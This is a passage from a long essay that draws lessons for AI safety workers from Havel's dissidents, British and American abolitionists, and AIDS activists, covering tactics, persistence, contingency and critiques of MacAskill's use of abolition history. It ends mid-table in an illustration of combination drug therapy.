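Charter 77 probably mattered to what Czechoslovaks did when communism collapsed across the region, but it would be hard to argue that it caused the collapse. In 1978 Havel had written about "isolated generals without an army", who keep political thinking alive in the worst times and are ready to contribute when change becomes possible. In 1989 he was one of them, and people trusted him enough to make him president. His career fits Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for an unexpected opportunity, though dissidents who were just as ready in other years never got the chance.

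### Disagreeing from inside an AI company

Another story in Havel's essay is closer to the position of someone who works for an AI company and disagrees with it. In 1974 Havel worked in a brewery under a man he calls Š, who became a dissident by trying to do his job well. Š loved making beer and was always suggesting improvements. The managers had better political connections but knew less about brewing, and they obstructed him. Š eventually wrote to the manager's superior to explain why the brewery was the worst in the district. The manager had friends in the Communist Party, so officials labelled Š a political saboteur and moved him to an unskilled job at another brewery.

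Havel didn't conclude that honest people should leave official institutions. He thought the brewer Š might have won his dispute with the brewery's manager, and he refused to condemn people who kept their positions and did good work. He said there was no general way to tell when such work begins to do more harm than good. AI safety workers deciding whether to stay at a company face the same difficulty.

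Preference falsification could happen inside an AI company. Employees who think their employer is taking too much risk may keep quiet because everyone else seems content. A joint letter, such as the one by AI company employees in 2026, lets them see how many colleagues share their concerns.

But an AI company doesn't rely on everyone pretending to agree. Evan Hubinger voiced his fears publicly and stayed at Anthropic. Casey points out that living in truth has much less impact in a free society, where people can already express all sorts of opinions. A company needs skilled staff, computing power and money more than a show of unanimity, so employees probably have more leverage when they threaten to stop working than when they say what they think.

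Critics inside AI companies also risk much less than Havel did. They may lose salary, shares or influence, but they don't expect four years in prison. When the penalty for speaking is milder, silence is weaker evidence of hidden disagreement, because more of those who disagree are willing to say so. And even if everyone at one company admitted to serious doubts, its competitors could carry on, and researchers would be no closer to knowing how to align a superintelligent system.

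Havel's argument applies most directly when employees have to endorse something they think is false, such as a safety assessment that understates a danger. Each signature makes the assessment look more credible and makes it harder for the next person to object, much as the slogans in Havel's town reinforced one another. An employee can refuse to sign without first working out whether refusing will change the company's decision.

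## British and American abolitionists

Most of the people who first campaigned against slavery in the British Empire died long before Britain abolished it, whereas Havel lived to see the end of the regime he had opposed. Quakers in Pennsylvania were protesting against slavery by 1688, but Britain did not ban its slave trade until 1807, and did not pass a law to free the people enslaved in most of its colonies until 1833. In the United States, slavery expanded for decades while abolitionists campaigned against it, and it ended in a civil war.

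### The early Quakers

*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) describes how four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest in 1688 that appealed to the Golden Rule. Other Quakers passed it from one meeting to the next without acting on it. Many of them owned or traded slaves, and anyone who objected was likely to make enemies.

The Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay (1682–1759) made many enemies. He was a dwarf from Essex who had seen slavery as a merchant in Barbados before he moved to Pennsylvania. Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of* describes him striding into a large Quaker meeting in September 1738, wearing a great coat over a military uniform and carrying a sword and a hollowed-out book with a bladder of red juice inside. Lay denounced slaveholders, ran the sword through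 the book and spattered the people near him with what looked like blood. He once kept a neighbour's child at his house to show the parents how Africans felt when slavers took their children.

The Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay. Ralph Sandiford, an earlier critic of slavery, had fared worse and died in 1733 at about forty. Three years later, Lay wrote in *Many Worthy Men Have Borne Testimony against This Foul Sin* that Sandiford had suffered "great perplexity of mind". Lay said that false prophets had led Quakers into sin, that his soul grieved for them, and that God was his witness. A man who thinks God has told him to give a warning has done his duty once he gives it, even if nobody listens.

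In 1758 the Quakers of the Philadelphia region finally decided to penalize members who bought or sold slaves. According to American Heritage, the penalty was expulsion, but Quakers in the World's *Benjamin Lay* describes a milder one, exclusion from business meetings. They did not expel people simply for owning slaves until 1776. When Lay heard about the 1758 decision, he said "I can now die in peace", and he died the following year. *Benjamin Lay (1681-1759) of Colchester, London, Barbadoes, Philadelphia* records that fifty years later almost every Quaker family in Philadelphia had a picture of him.

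John Woolman (1720–1772) was a tailor and shopkeeper from New Jersey. As a young man he wrote out a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to, and it troubled him afterwards. He spent much of his life visiting slaveholding Quakers and reasoning with them in private, and when he stayed in their houses he insisted on paying the enslaved people who served him. Anthony Benezet (1713–1784), a Philadelphia schoolteacher, taught Black children and wrote pamphlets about the slave trade. Both men died before the British abolition campaign began.

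The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he thinks organised opposition to slavery began among Quakers partly because they had no priesthood that could silence dissenters. They also disapproved of violence and were uneasy about wealth, and slavery involved a great deal of both. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, enslaved people usually made up only 5 or 10% of the population, so Quakers knew slavery well but could question it without threatening the whole economy. In Barbados, where sugar planters depended on slavery, Quakers quickly silenced their dissenters.

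Quaker reformers at first tried to restore the purity of their own society. Persuading a few thousand fellow believers was very difficult and took about forty years, but it was more feasible than ending slavery throughout the British Empire, which would have looked absurdly ambitious in 1738.

### The campaign against the slave trade

In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, won a prize for an essay on slavery that drew on Benezet's work, and afterward he couldn't stop thinking about the subject. In May 1787 he and eleven other men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade.

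British abolitionists targeted the slave trade rather than slavery itself. Parliament could regulate British ships without seizing anyone's property. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, explains that they expected slavery to decline steadily once owners could not buy more people. Most did not present the ban as a first step towards emancipation.

Clarkson toured the ports to collect evidence, while William Wilberforce argued the case in Parliament. Understanding Slavery's *Campaigning against Slavery* describes how Clarkson displayed the shackles that slavers used on their captives. He also told audiences how many British sailors died on the voyages, in case they cared less about Africans. The campaigners circulated a diagram showing 454 people packed into the hold of the slave ship *Brookes*. By 1792 they had sent Parliament more than 500 petitions, and Clarkson estimated that 300,000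 people had given up sugar grown by slaves.

Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that nobody could have predicted how fast the movement would spread. But most people in Britain had never owned a slave or depended on anyone who did. While the sugar boycott took a little sacrifice, Brown observes that signing a petition in a town like Nottingham was morally satisfying and took none, so the many signatures are weaker evidence of commitment than they look.

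The House of Commons was harder to persuade. It voted on the trade several times, with these results among others:

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Abolish the slave trade | 88 | 163 | Defeated |
| 1792 | Abolish it gradually | 230 | 85 | Postponed by the House of Lords |
| 1796 | Abolish the slave trade | 70 | 74 | Defeated |
| 1807 | Abolish the slave trade | 283 | 16 | Became law |

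Wilberforce lost by four votes in 1796 and complained that enough of his supporters to win had been at the opera or in the country. By then the public campaign had nearly vanished. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had risen in 1791, France had executed its king, and Britain was at war with the French revolutionaries, so opponents could portray any reformer as a friend of revolution. The government tried several radicals for treason in 1794 and restricted public meetings the next year. The London committee met less often, then stopped meeting for several years. A few committed people kept the campaign alive through this period, which sociologists would call abeyance.

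In his 1808 history of the campaign against the slave trade, Thomas Clarkson recalled that he had travelled more than 35,000 miles in seven years, often by night, and had corresponded with 400 people. By 1794 his voice and memory were failing and he could not continue. He bought a farm in the Lake District, married and wrote a book about the Quakers. Around 1804 he returned to the campaign and toured the country again to revive it.

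Brown describes abolition as essentially Clarkson's only work until 1807, which overlooks his absence from the campaign for most of a decade. His absence probably did the campaign little harm, because touring and petitioning could achieve almost nothing in those years. Wilberforce, who had a seat in Parliament and many other interests, kept introducing bills that failed.

The final success owed a lot to luck and some clever drafting. In 1806 the abolitionists supported a bill that banned British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented it as a wartime measure against Britain's enemies, and it cut off a large part of the trade before the defenders of slavery had properly organised against it. The prime minister, William Pitt, had also just died, and the new ministry included several long-standing supporters of abolition, though they had not come to power because of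 it. The ministry lasted about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its members could agree on.

### From abolition to emancipation

Slavery persisted after 1807, though the committee had hoped it would wither. British slaveholders kept the people they had, and traders from other countries continued to ship captives. More Africans crossed the Atlantic as captives in the 1820s than in any earlier decade except the 1780s. The abolitionists asked for a register of enslaved people to detect smuggling, then for better treatment. When the planters refused to cooperate, the abolitionists began to campaign for gradual emancipation.

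British abolitionists founded a new society in 1823 to campaign against slavery. The next year Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had taken over leadership of the campaign in Parliament from Wilberforce, reportedly said he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years. The planters had powerful friends in government, and many wealthy people who disliked slavery were nervous about letting Parliament confiscate property.

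Two events in less than a year improved the abolitionists' prospects. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica began a rebellion, which the authorities brutally crushed. The Reform Act of 1832 then gave more men the vote and removed many of the seats that had protected the planters. The new Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. Wilberforce died that July, three days after learning it was sure to pass.

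The act freed about 800,000 people, but most had to work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of its annual spending, and paid the freed people nothing. It borrowed money for the payment and finished repaying the loan in 2015. Brown thinks the payment reassured property owners in Britain that emancipation did not threaten them. The payment was unjust, but there is a good chance the act would not have passed without it.

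Frederick Douglass, an American abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, argued in a speech in August 1857 that British campaigners and rebellious slaves had together produced emancipation. The campaigners had shown that slavery was wrong, he said, and the slaves had shown that it was also dangerous. He was correcting the traditional story, which gives Wilberforce and his friends most of the credit.

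The evidence supports him on 1833. Members of Parliament who had tolerated slavery for decades now feared another rising, and missionaries whom the Jamaican planters had persecuted came home and told congregations what they had seen. Animal Charity Evaluators, a research group that has also studied the movement, notes that an unsuccessful rising in Demerara in the 1820s had also made British opinion more favourable to emancipation.

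The revolution in Saint-Domingue at first helped the opponents of abolition by frightening Parliament. Britain sent an army to seize the colony and lost thousands of men there. By 1804 the rebels had defeated the French, ended slavery and founded Haiti. Theirs was the most direct success in this history, because they freed themselves without waiting for Parliament to be persuaded.

Brown says it is extraordinary that enslaved people rebelled at all, given that a person who crossed an owner might lose an ear or an arm. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, former slaves living in Britain, could oppose slavery more safely, and they published books describing what had happened to them. Most white abolitionists never asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves.

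### The American campaign

The United States banned the import of slaves from 1808, but its enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The London committee's reasoning implied that slavery would decline once imports ended. The population grew mostly because the children of enslaved women were born into slavery, and the demand for cotton made enslaved people very profitable to their owners.

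White Southerners lived with slavery and many depended on it, so abolitionists could not win them over with petitions. Buying out slaveholders, which had worked in Britain, was also much less practical in the United States, because enslaved Americans had a market value of roughly $3 billion in 1860, nearly fifty times what the federal government spent that year.

American abolitionists also faced violence in the North. In 1837 a mob in Illinois killed Elijah Lovejoy, a newspaper editor, as he defended his printing press. Three years later the movement split when William Lloyd Garrison's supporters in the American Anti-Slavery Society elected a woman, Abby Kelley, to its business committee, and his opponents left to set up a rival organisation. Abolitionists also disagreed about politics. Garrison thought slavery had so corrupted the constitution that they should not vote, but some of those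 who disagreed ran a candidate for president in 1840 and won about 7,000 votes out of more than two million.

Then the law got worse. In 1850 Congress made it easier for slaveholders to recapture people who had fled to the North. In March 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in the Dred Scott case that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the western territories.

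Two months later Douglass told an audience in New York that his hopes "were never brighter than now". He pointed out that politicians had repeatedly announced a final settlement of the slavery question, and that each settlement had only led to a bigger quarrel. He thought the ruling would wake up Northerners who had ignored everything milder, and he believed that God would overrule the court.

By early 1861 Douglass was less hopeful. Abraham Lincoln had become president and had promised to leave slavery alone where it existed and to enforce the law on fugitive slaves. Douglass had argued for years that Black Americans should stay and fight for their rights, but he now booked a passage to Haiti so that he could report on the country to readers who were thinking of moving there. He planned only to visit, but he would hardly have planned to scout a refuge if he had still been as hopeful as he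 was in 1857. In April, before his ship sailed, Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter and the Civil War began. Douglass cancelled the trip, telling his readers that the past few days had transformed the prospects of Black Americans.

His 1857 argument turned out to be roughly right, but he nearly lost confidence in it just before events supported it. In March 1861, he could not have known that he was about to see the opening he had predicted. Someone with the same evidence and courage could reasonably have decided to leave.

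American emancipation came through the Civil War. Lincoln at first fought to preserve the Union. Hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to Northern armies, which forced his government to decide what to do with them. About 180,000 Black men served as Union soldiers. Lincoln declared the slaves in rebel territory free in 1863, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, except as a punishment for crime. The war killed around 700,000 people.

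Abolitionists had hoped to persuade slaveholders, and failed. But they helped make slavery impossible for Northern politicians to ignore, which alarmed the South and contributed to its decision to secede. Without the campaign there might have been no war in 1861, and without the war slavery could have survived for decades. The abolitionists therefore had a large effect, but it came through a war that most of them had wanted to avoid.

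### What kept them going

Many abolitionists believed that they would answer to God for their conduct, not for its results. Angelina Grimké, who came from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, wrote in an 1836 appeal to Southern women, "Duty is ours and events are God's." Someone who believes this can fail for thirty years without feeling that the work has been pointless.

Religious people were on both sides of the slavery debate, however. Christian theologians had defended slavery for well over a thousand years, and churches had owned slaves. Religious abolitionists also disagreed about strategy. Garrison rejected elections because of his religious convictions. Douglass was religious too, but he broke with Garrison in 1851 and decided that abolitionists should use the Constitution and the vote.

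Smaller goals also let abolitionists see results while slavery continued. Woolman could persuade one household to free the people it owned, and a British committee could deliver its petition. Douglass sheltered fugitives on their way to Canada at his home in Rochester, New York, and his help mattered enormously to each of them. He later wrote that, as a way of destroying slavery, this was like trying to "bail out the ocean with a teaspoon", but that each person who got away brought him unspeakable joy.

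Others got less lofty rewards. Brown portrays the young Clarkson as hoping to make his name through the cause, and doubts that anyone becomes a major actor in the world without being "on an ego trip". Opposing slavery let Quakers show who they were. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable. Brown found only one abolitionist, Benezet, who cared about abolition more than any other purpose, but he doesn't regard the rest as insincere. Such rewards probably helped keep people in the campaign, as friendship did among the Soviet dissidents.

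White abolitionists could leave the cause behind more easily than Black abolitionists could. Clarkson could retire to a farm when his health broke, and a white American who tired of the cause could stop going to meetings. Douglass was already famous but still legally a slave when British supporters bought his freedom in 1846. Two years later he wrote that his brother and at least three of his sisters were still in slavery. Free Black people in the North risked kidnapping, and from 1850 they could be taken south after a hearing at which they could not testify.

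Black American abolitionists could leave the country, as Douglass nearly did, but leaving would not free their enslaved relatives. Many persisted to defend themselves and their families and did not need a philosophy of hope to explain why, so it is misleading to treat their persistence mainly as a feat of motivation.

### Was abolition bound to come?

If slavery was already doomed, the abolitionists deserve less credit and their example is less encouraging. Eric Williams, a historian and later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made the best-known economic case that it was doomed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped finance Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that the new industrial economy then had no use for the declining sugar colonies and their protected markets. In his account, Britain abolished slavery once it was no longer profitable.

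The historian Seymour Drescher attacked this argument in *Econocide* (1977). The title expresses his view that Britain deliberately damaged a thriving part of its own economy. Before abolition, its colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. After emancipation, the price of sugar rose by about half, which cost British consumers an estimated £21 million over seven years. Britain also spent heavily on naval patrols to suppress other countries' slave trades, which would have made little sense if the trade was dying anyway.

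Brown, like most historians of the subject, accepts the main point. He knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. But he concedes that slavery had weakened in some places, including Barbados, and that Britain had strategic reasons to ban the trade in 1807. He thinks historians still have work to do on how abolition was connected to industrialisation, since both happened in Britain at about the same time.

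Even if Williams was wrong about profits, abolition may not have depended on a few campaigners. The historian David Eltis thinks the spread of liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely. Once people believed that everyone had a right not to be coerced, slavery became hard to defend. But people can live with an inconsistency for a very long time. The United States kept slavery for almost ninety years after declaring that all men were created equal.

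Brown's own explanation, in *Moral Capital* (2006), starts from the gap between disapproving of something and acting on it. Plenty of people in the eighteenth century thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it, much as many people today feel uneasy about eating meat and eat it anyway. The quarrel that led to the American Revolution changed this. British writers mocked American slaveholders for demanding liberty, and the Americans blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone. But once slavery was somebody's fault, it no longer seemed to be just the way the world worked, and opposing it became a way to show one's virtue. A few people then used this opportunity to start a movement.

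Brown thinks the most unlikely step was starting the movement. Once it existed, he told 80,000 Hours, success was "far more likely", because there was always a lobby and a sympathetic public ready for a change in politics. On this view, Wilberforce's position after the defeat of 1796 was less hopeless than it seemed, because he was waiting for a favourable government, and governments change fairly often. Lay, by contrast, had no movement behind him and no reason to expect one.

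Brown's statements about the odds are not entirely consistent. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but he has said elsewhere that he is not calling abolition unlikely, only denying that it was a natural result of modernisation. He also accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. The uncertainty is hard to reduce because the later abolitions are not independent evidence. France, Spain and others acted after the British example and often under British pressure. Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain is too strong, since Haiti did so by revolution, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, seven years before the London committee met.

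The campaigners' work was worth doing even if abolition was certain to come eventually, because enslaved people were suffering in the meantime. If the campaigners brought British emancipation forward by only ten years, they spared 800,000 people a total of about 8 million years of slavery, ignoring births and deaths.

### MacAskill's use of the history

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that people should give great weight to the interests of future generations. A review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, describes his method for estimating a change's long-term value. He multiplies its significance (how good it is while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway, and how much later). Abolition scores high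 on the first two. If it was also contingent, it is among the most valuable things any group of activists has done.

MacAskill finds merit in both Eltis's view and Brown's, but he thinks readers should take seriously that slavery could have remained legal and widespread to this day. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape before it sets. The British campaign began in a period when society could still be shaped, and he thinks we are living in another. He also worries that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could fix in place whatever values are dominant when it arrives.

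MacAskill keeps a print of Benjamin Lay beside his computer, as Quakers once did in their homes, and urges readers to be "weirdos like him". Wyman-McCarthy, a historian of antislavery, calls this lesson motivational rather than strategic. He also notices that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the activists' choices. The difference matters to anyone hoping to imitate the activists, because a person can copy Lay's stubbornness but can't bring about an event like the American Revolution. In most decades, stubbornness like his would have failed, and it probably often did.

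The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery, when revolution, war and payments to slaveowners did much to end it. MacAskill's book singles out Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue, and Schliesser could not recall any mention of the American Civil War. MacAskill explains that he focuses on people who attacked slavery despite benefiting from it because their opposition is surprising, unlike the resistance of enslaved people, and so is more informative about whether abolition was contingent.

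A chapter on contingency is defensible, but it doesn't show readers how such causes win. Moral persuasion won a majority in Britain, where few voters owned slaves and the government could compensate those who did. It failed in the American South and among the French planters of Saint-Domingue.

*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, accuses MacAskill of making a straw man of Williams. It points out that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. But Williams made two claims, that slavery helped finance industry and that economic change then ended slavery. Blackburn's book is about how slavery in the Americas grew, so it seems to support the first claim, and MacAskill needs to reject only the second.

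The essay's complaint about Lay is better founded. MacAskill takes his account from Marcus Rediker's biography, but leaves out Rediker's point that Lay wanted to abolish slavery as part of a wider rejection of the values of the marketplace. The omission doesn't affect MacAskill's argument about contingency, but it makes Lay easier to admire for readers who would have found his other opinions irritating, as his neighbours did.

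### The Sentience Institute's lessons

The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies extend moral concern to new groups, has looked to the same history for practical advice. In its study for campaigners against animal farming, Anthis and Anthis recommend putting political campaigns ahead of changing consumers' behaviour, and choosing a large target that the public can accept, as the London committee did with the slave trade. They think smaller reforms usually build momentum if campaigners present them as steps towards abolition. They also suggest looking for indirect measures like the wartime bill of 1806.

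Sentience Institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* compares five such studies and reaches broadly similar conclusions, though it advises campaigners to look for ways to bypass public opinion. It recommends that movements to protect future beings, including any AI systems that turn out to be sentient, build a credible, professional organisation before trying a wider range of tactics.

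Sentience Institute picks its cases for how closely they resemble the causes it cares about, according to its *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*. This makes the cases more relevant to its readers, but five are too few to reliably separate the effects of good tactics from those of good circumstances. The American abolitionists got their equivalent of the London committee's great intermediate victory in 1808, when the ban on importing enslaved people took effect, but slavery still grew nearly everywhere it was legal.

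One of the British lessons is that dramatic protests may not work before the public broadly supports the goal. Almost nobody agreed with Lay when he staged his dramatic protest with a sword and red juice, yet the Quakers moved in his direction twenty years later. Woolman's quiet visits may deserve more of the credit, or they may have gone better because slaveholders had already met Lay. Both men were at work in Philadelphia, and there is no comparison case that would let us separate their effects.

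## AIDS activists before there were effective drugs

British abolitionists who lost a vote in Parliament could bring back their bill the next year. AIDS activists in the 1980s were trying to save people who might have only a year or two to live, in some cases including themselves. They also needed an effective drug, which no government could grant and nobody yet knew how to make. Some AI safety workers are in a similar position. They expect to have only a few years, and even if they persuaded every politician, nobody would yet know how to align a superintelligent system.

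### The outlook in 1987

AIDS destroys the immune system, leaving people open to infections and cancers that a healthy body would resist. In Michigan Public's *How To Demand A Medical Breakthrough*, Mike Petrelis recalls a doctor telling him in 1985, when he was 26, that with luck he had six months to two years to live. He survived, but most people diagnosed then did not. Gay organisations had responded mainly by looking after the sick. David Barr, a young lawyer who helped set up support services, found the work vital but never satisfying, because "we lost everybody".

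The first drug against HIV was AZT. According to *Impure Science*, Epstein's (1996) history of the conflicts over AIDS research, researchers stopped the main trial early, when 19 of the 137 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 taking AZT. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT on 20 March 1987. It cost $8,000 to $10,000 a year, and about a fifth of the patients who took it in the trial had needed blood transfusions. Because the trial had ended so soon, nobody knew how long the benefit would last.

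The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) formed in New York the same month, after the writer Larry Kramer called for a more political response. Sarah Schulman, a member who later spent eighteen years interviewing other members for the ACT UP Oral History Project, told Ordower in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization* that a 1986 Supreme Court ruling had helped lead to the group's formation. The court had upheld laws against gay sex in the middle of the epidemic, and people who had been hiding their sexuality became angry enough to demonstrate.

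Avram Finkelstein, one of ACT UP's founders, said in Waging Nonviolence's *What activists who fought the AIDS crisis can teach us about organizing* that many members "felt that we were dying and were going to die anyway". He was explaining why a few had discussed killing themselves with bombs to draw attention to the cause. But most of the 413 New York members in a survey Epstein cites did not have HIV. Many had joined because their friends were dying, so members' fear for their own lives explains only part of ACT UP's energy.

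### The FDA protest and the parallel track

Companies normally test a new drug's safety on a few people in phase I, then spend years finding out whether it works. ACT UP argued that people who would die in the meantime should be free to take the risk of using an unproven drug. Barr wanted to protest at the FDA's offices in Rockville, Maryland, because the officials there made the decisions, while activists in other cities preferred the Capitol. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand people protested at the FDA. Some lay down holding cardboard tombstones with messages such as "I got the placebo". The police arrested about two hundred protesters. The organisers had brought people with AIDS from cities around the country so that their local newspapers would have someone to interview.

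The activists had also written a 35-page handbook on how the FDA worked. When agency officials met them two weeks later, Barr and his colleagues raised about five issues instead of reading out all forty demands. Petrelis thought ACT UP needed its public anger, and Barr thought it needed a strategy, but the campaign against the FDA had both.

Jim Eigo, a playwright in the New York group, helped design its most important proposal, the parallel track. People who could not join a trial would receive the experimental drug free once it had passed phase I, while the trial continued. Many researchers feared this would ruin the trials, because nobody would accept a chance of getting a placebo if they could have the drug for certain.

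Activists replied that desperate patients were already ruining the trials. During the AZT study, some patients in Miami opened their capsules to taste whether they contained the bitter drug, and others reportedly pooled their pills so everyone would get some. The activists argued that if patients could get a drug outside a trial, those who volunteered for one would have less reason to cheat. Blood tests suggested that cheating was rarer than the stories implied, but the argument still suited its audience, because the scientists wanted reliable data.

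Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, endorsed the parallel track in June 1989. He said he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people into trials. Kramer had called him an incompetent idiot, but other activists had been meeting with him for months. By 1991 more than 35,000 people had received the drug ddI without joining a trial.

### How lay members learned the science

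Mark Harrington was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a roughly foot-high stack of papers on a single treatment. She understood nothing at first, but after reading it about ten times, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing. The activists also had some help from professionals such as Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist who taught new recruits in New York.

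Epstein found that scientists treated activists very differently once the activists had learned the language of the science. When Lein could discuss a trial intelligently, researchers who had dismissed her because of her mohawk felt bound by their own standards to answer her. Activists also knew things about patients that the researchers had missed. For example, trials routinely excluded people with abnormal liver tests, which shut out many people with haemophilia. Jonathan Wadleigh, who had haemophilia, campaigned to relax the rule.

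In May 1990 a thousand activists demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. After a year of campaigning by activists, the NIH opened the meetings of its AIDS trials network and gave community representatives seats on the committees.

Success divided the movement, because members who had mastered the science now had regular access to officials and others did not. According to Schulman, women in ACT UP fought for two years to get a meeting with Fauci. Their concerns were urgent, since trials largely excluded women and the official definition of AIDS left out symptoms that only women had. Some of the women proposed that ACT UP stop meeting officials for six months. Harrington was baffled that anyone would give up access just as they had won it. He and several colleagues left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG's *Reforming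 NIH AIDS Research, Boosting the Budget, and Revitalizing the Basic Science* (Harrington, 2012) dates the group's founding to January 1992.

### The failure of the early drugs

By then activists had won much of what they had asked for in 1988, and people were dying faster than ever. In late 1991 a promising new class of drugs had failed because HIV mutated to resist them within weeks. Peter Staley, another founder of TAG, told a newspaper, "As far as I'm concerned I'm going to die." His forecast was reasonable at the time, though he lived to see effective treatment.

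Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves responded by reading every AIDS grant the NIH had made. In a report that TAG presented in 1992, they argued that faster approval and better trials would achieve little unless scientists found better drugs to test, so activists would have to get involved in basic research on the virus and the immune system. They admitted that they were less qualified for this, because being ill had taught them a lot about trials but nothing about molecular biology. Gonsalves observed in 1993, in a passage Harrington reproduces in *Once We Were Warriors*, that basic research had lacked powerful advocates because its relevance to patients was harder to see.

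In 1993 two trials discredited the existing treatments. Epstein reports their results, shown here with those of two earlier trials:

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AZT trial, 1986 | AIDS or related symptoms | AZT against placebo | 1 death against 19 |
| ACTG 019, 1989 | HIV but no symptoms | AZT (lower dose) against placebo | 11 developed AIDS against 33 |
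| Concorde, 1993 | HIV but no symptoms | AZT at once against AZT later | 92% alive after three years against 93% |
| ACTG 155, 1993 | Had already taken AZT | AZT and ddC against AZT alone | 39% became seriously ill or died against 42% |

The 1989 trial had persuaded American doctors to give AZT to people who still felt well, but it followed its participants for an average of only 55 weeks. The Concorde trial, in Britain and France, followed 1,749 people for longer. It gave AZT to half of them immediately and to most of the others only if they fell ill. As in the 1989 trial, those who started early showed some benefit at first, but it disappeared.

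American critics pointed out that Concorde used twice the dose that had since become standard. The researchers also counted 282 people in the group assigned to wait, even though they had chosen to start AZT before they had symptoms. This is normal practice, because people who switch treatments may differ from those who don't, but it makes a real benefit harder to detect. A large and lasting benefit would probably have shown up anyway, and a longer follow-up of the 1989 trial agreed with Concorde. AZT was still useful, though. A 1994 trial found that giving it to pregnant women cut the share of their babies who became infected from over a quarter to 8%.

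The other bad news came that June at the international AIDS conference in Berlin. Researchers had hoped that two drugs would work better than one, but the ACTG 155 trial found no significant difference. Margaret Fischl, who presented the results, emphasised a subgroup of patients who seemed to have benefited. TAG's members thought she was disguising a failure. Barr shouted that Fischl had staked her career on these drugs, whereas he had staked his life.

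The Treatment Action Group wanted patients to hear how bad the evidence was. In *The Crisis in AIDS Research*, Harrington (1993) quoted a fellow activist, Saundra Johnson, who said that telling people the truth "isn't taking away their hope" because they needed the truth to choose a treatment. He dedicated the report to eight members of a community advisory group who had died.

### How much evidence a new drug needs

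Activists had pressed the FDA to approve drugs before anyone knew whether they prolonged life. From 1992, the agency's rules let it approve drugs based on a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For HIV, the usual marker was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Companies had to complete the longer studies after approval.

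In April 1992 Harrington sat on the FDA panel that considered ddC. He recalls in *Before the Discovery of HAART* that he voted to approve it because people desperately needed new treatments, not because it looked effective. He now considers its benefits nonexistent. Kramer had once accused the FDA of withholding eight drugs, and ddC was the only one of them that the agency ever approved for HIV. Fewer good drugs were stuck in the approval process than activists had believed.

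Concorde made the problem worse, because the people who took AZT early had more CD4 cells than the others but did not live longer. Then in 1994 the drug company Roche sought accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor. These drugs block an enzyme that HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. Fewer than a thousand people had taken saquinavir, none for as long as a year. TAG asked the FDA for a trial with thousands of participants and proposed that other patients be able to get the drug while it ran.

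Many activists were furious. POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, reported that denunciations jammed the fax machines of treatment groups. Harrington admits that TAG had barely consulted anyone and became the most unpopular organisation in AIDS activism. Many of TAG's members had HIV themselves, but Lein, whose group ran a telephone hotline, thought they had lost touch with patients because they did not spend their days talking to people who wanted the drug.

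Someone likely to die within months has good reason to try a drug that probably won't help, provided it isn't too toxic. But people who fall ill later need to know whether the drug works, and they may never learn that if companies can sell it without proper trials. Saquinavir also carried a risk for those who took it, since a weak protease inhibitor could make their virus resistant to stronger ones. TAG was right to worry about saquinavir, because Roche had chosen far too low a dose and only about 4% of each dose reached patients' blood. But TAG's opponents were right to defend accelerated approval, which soon brought better protease inhibitors such as indinavir to patients quickly.

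A better test made the dispute less important. In January 1995 David Ho and colleagues measured the amount of virus in patients' blood directly and found that another protease inhibitor, ritonavir, cut it by 99% within two weeks, compared with about two thirds for ddC. Doctors could now see within weeks whether a drug was suppressing the virus, instead of waiting to count deaths.

### Three drugs at once

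Ritonavir also failed when patients took it alone, because HIV became resistant. A made-up example shows why combinations worked so much better. Suppose one virus particle in 10,000 resists any given drug, resistance to each drug arises independently, and an infected person produces 300 million new particles a day.

| Drugs taken together | Share of particles resisting all of them | New resistant particles |
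|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 a day |
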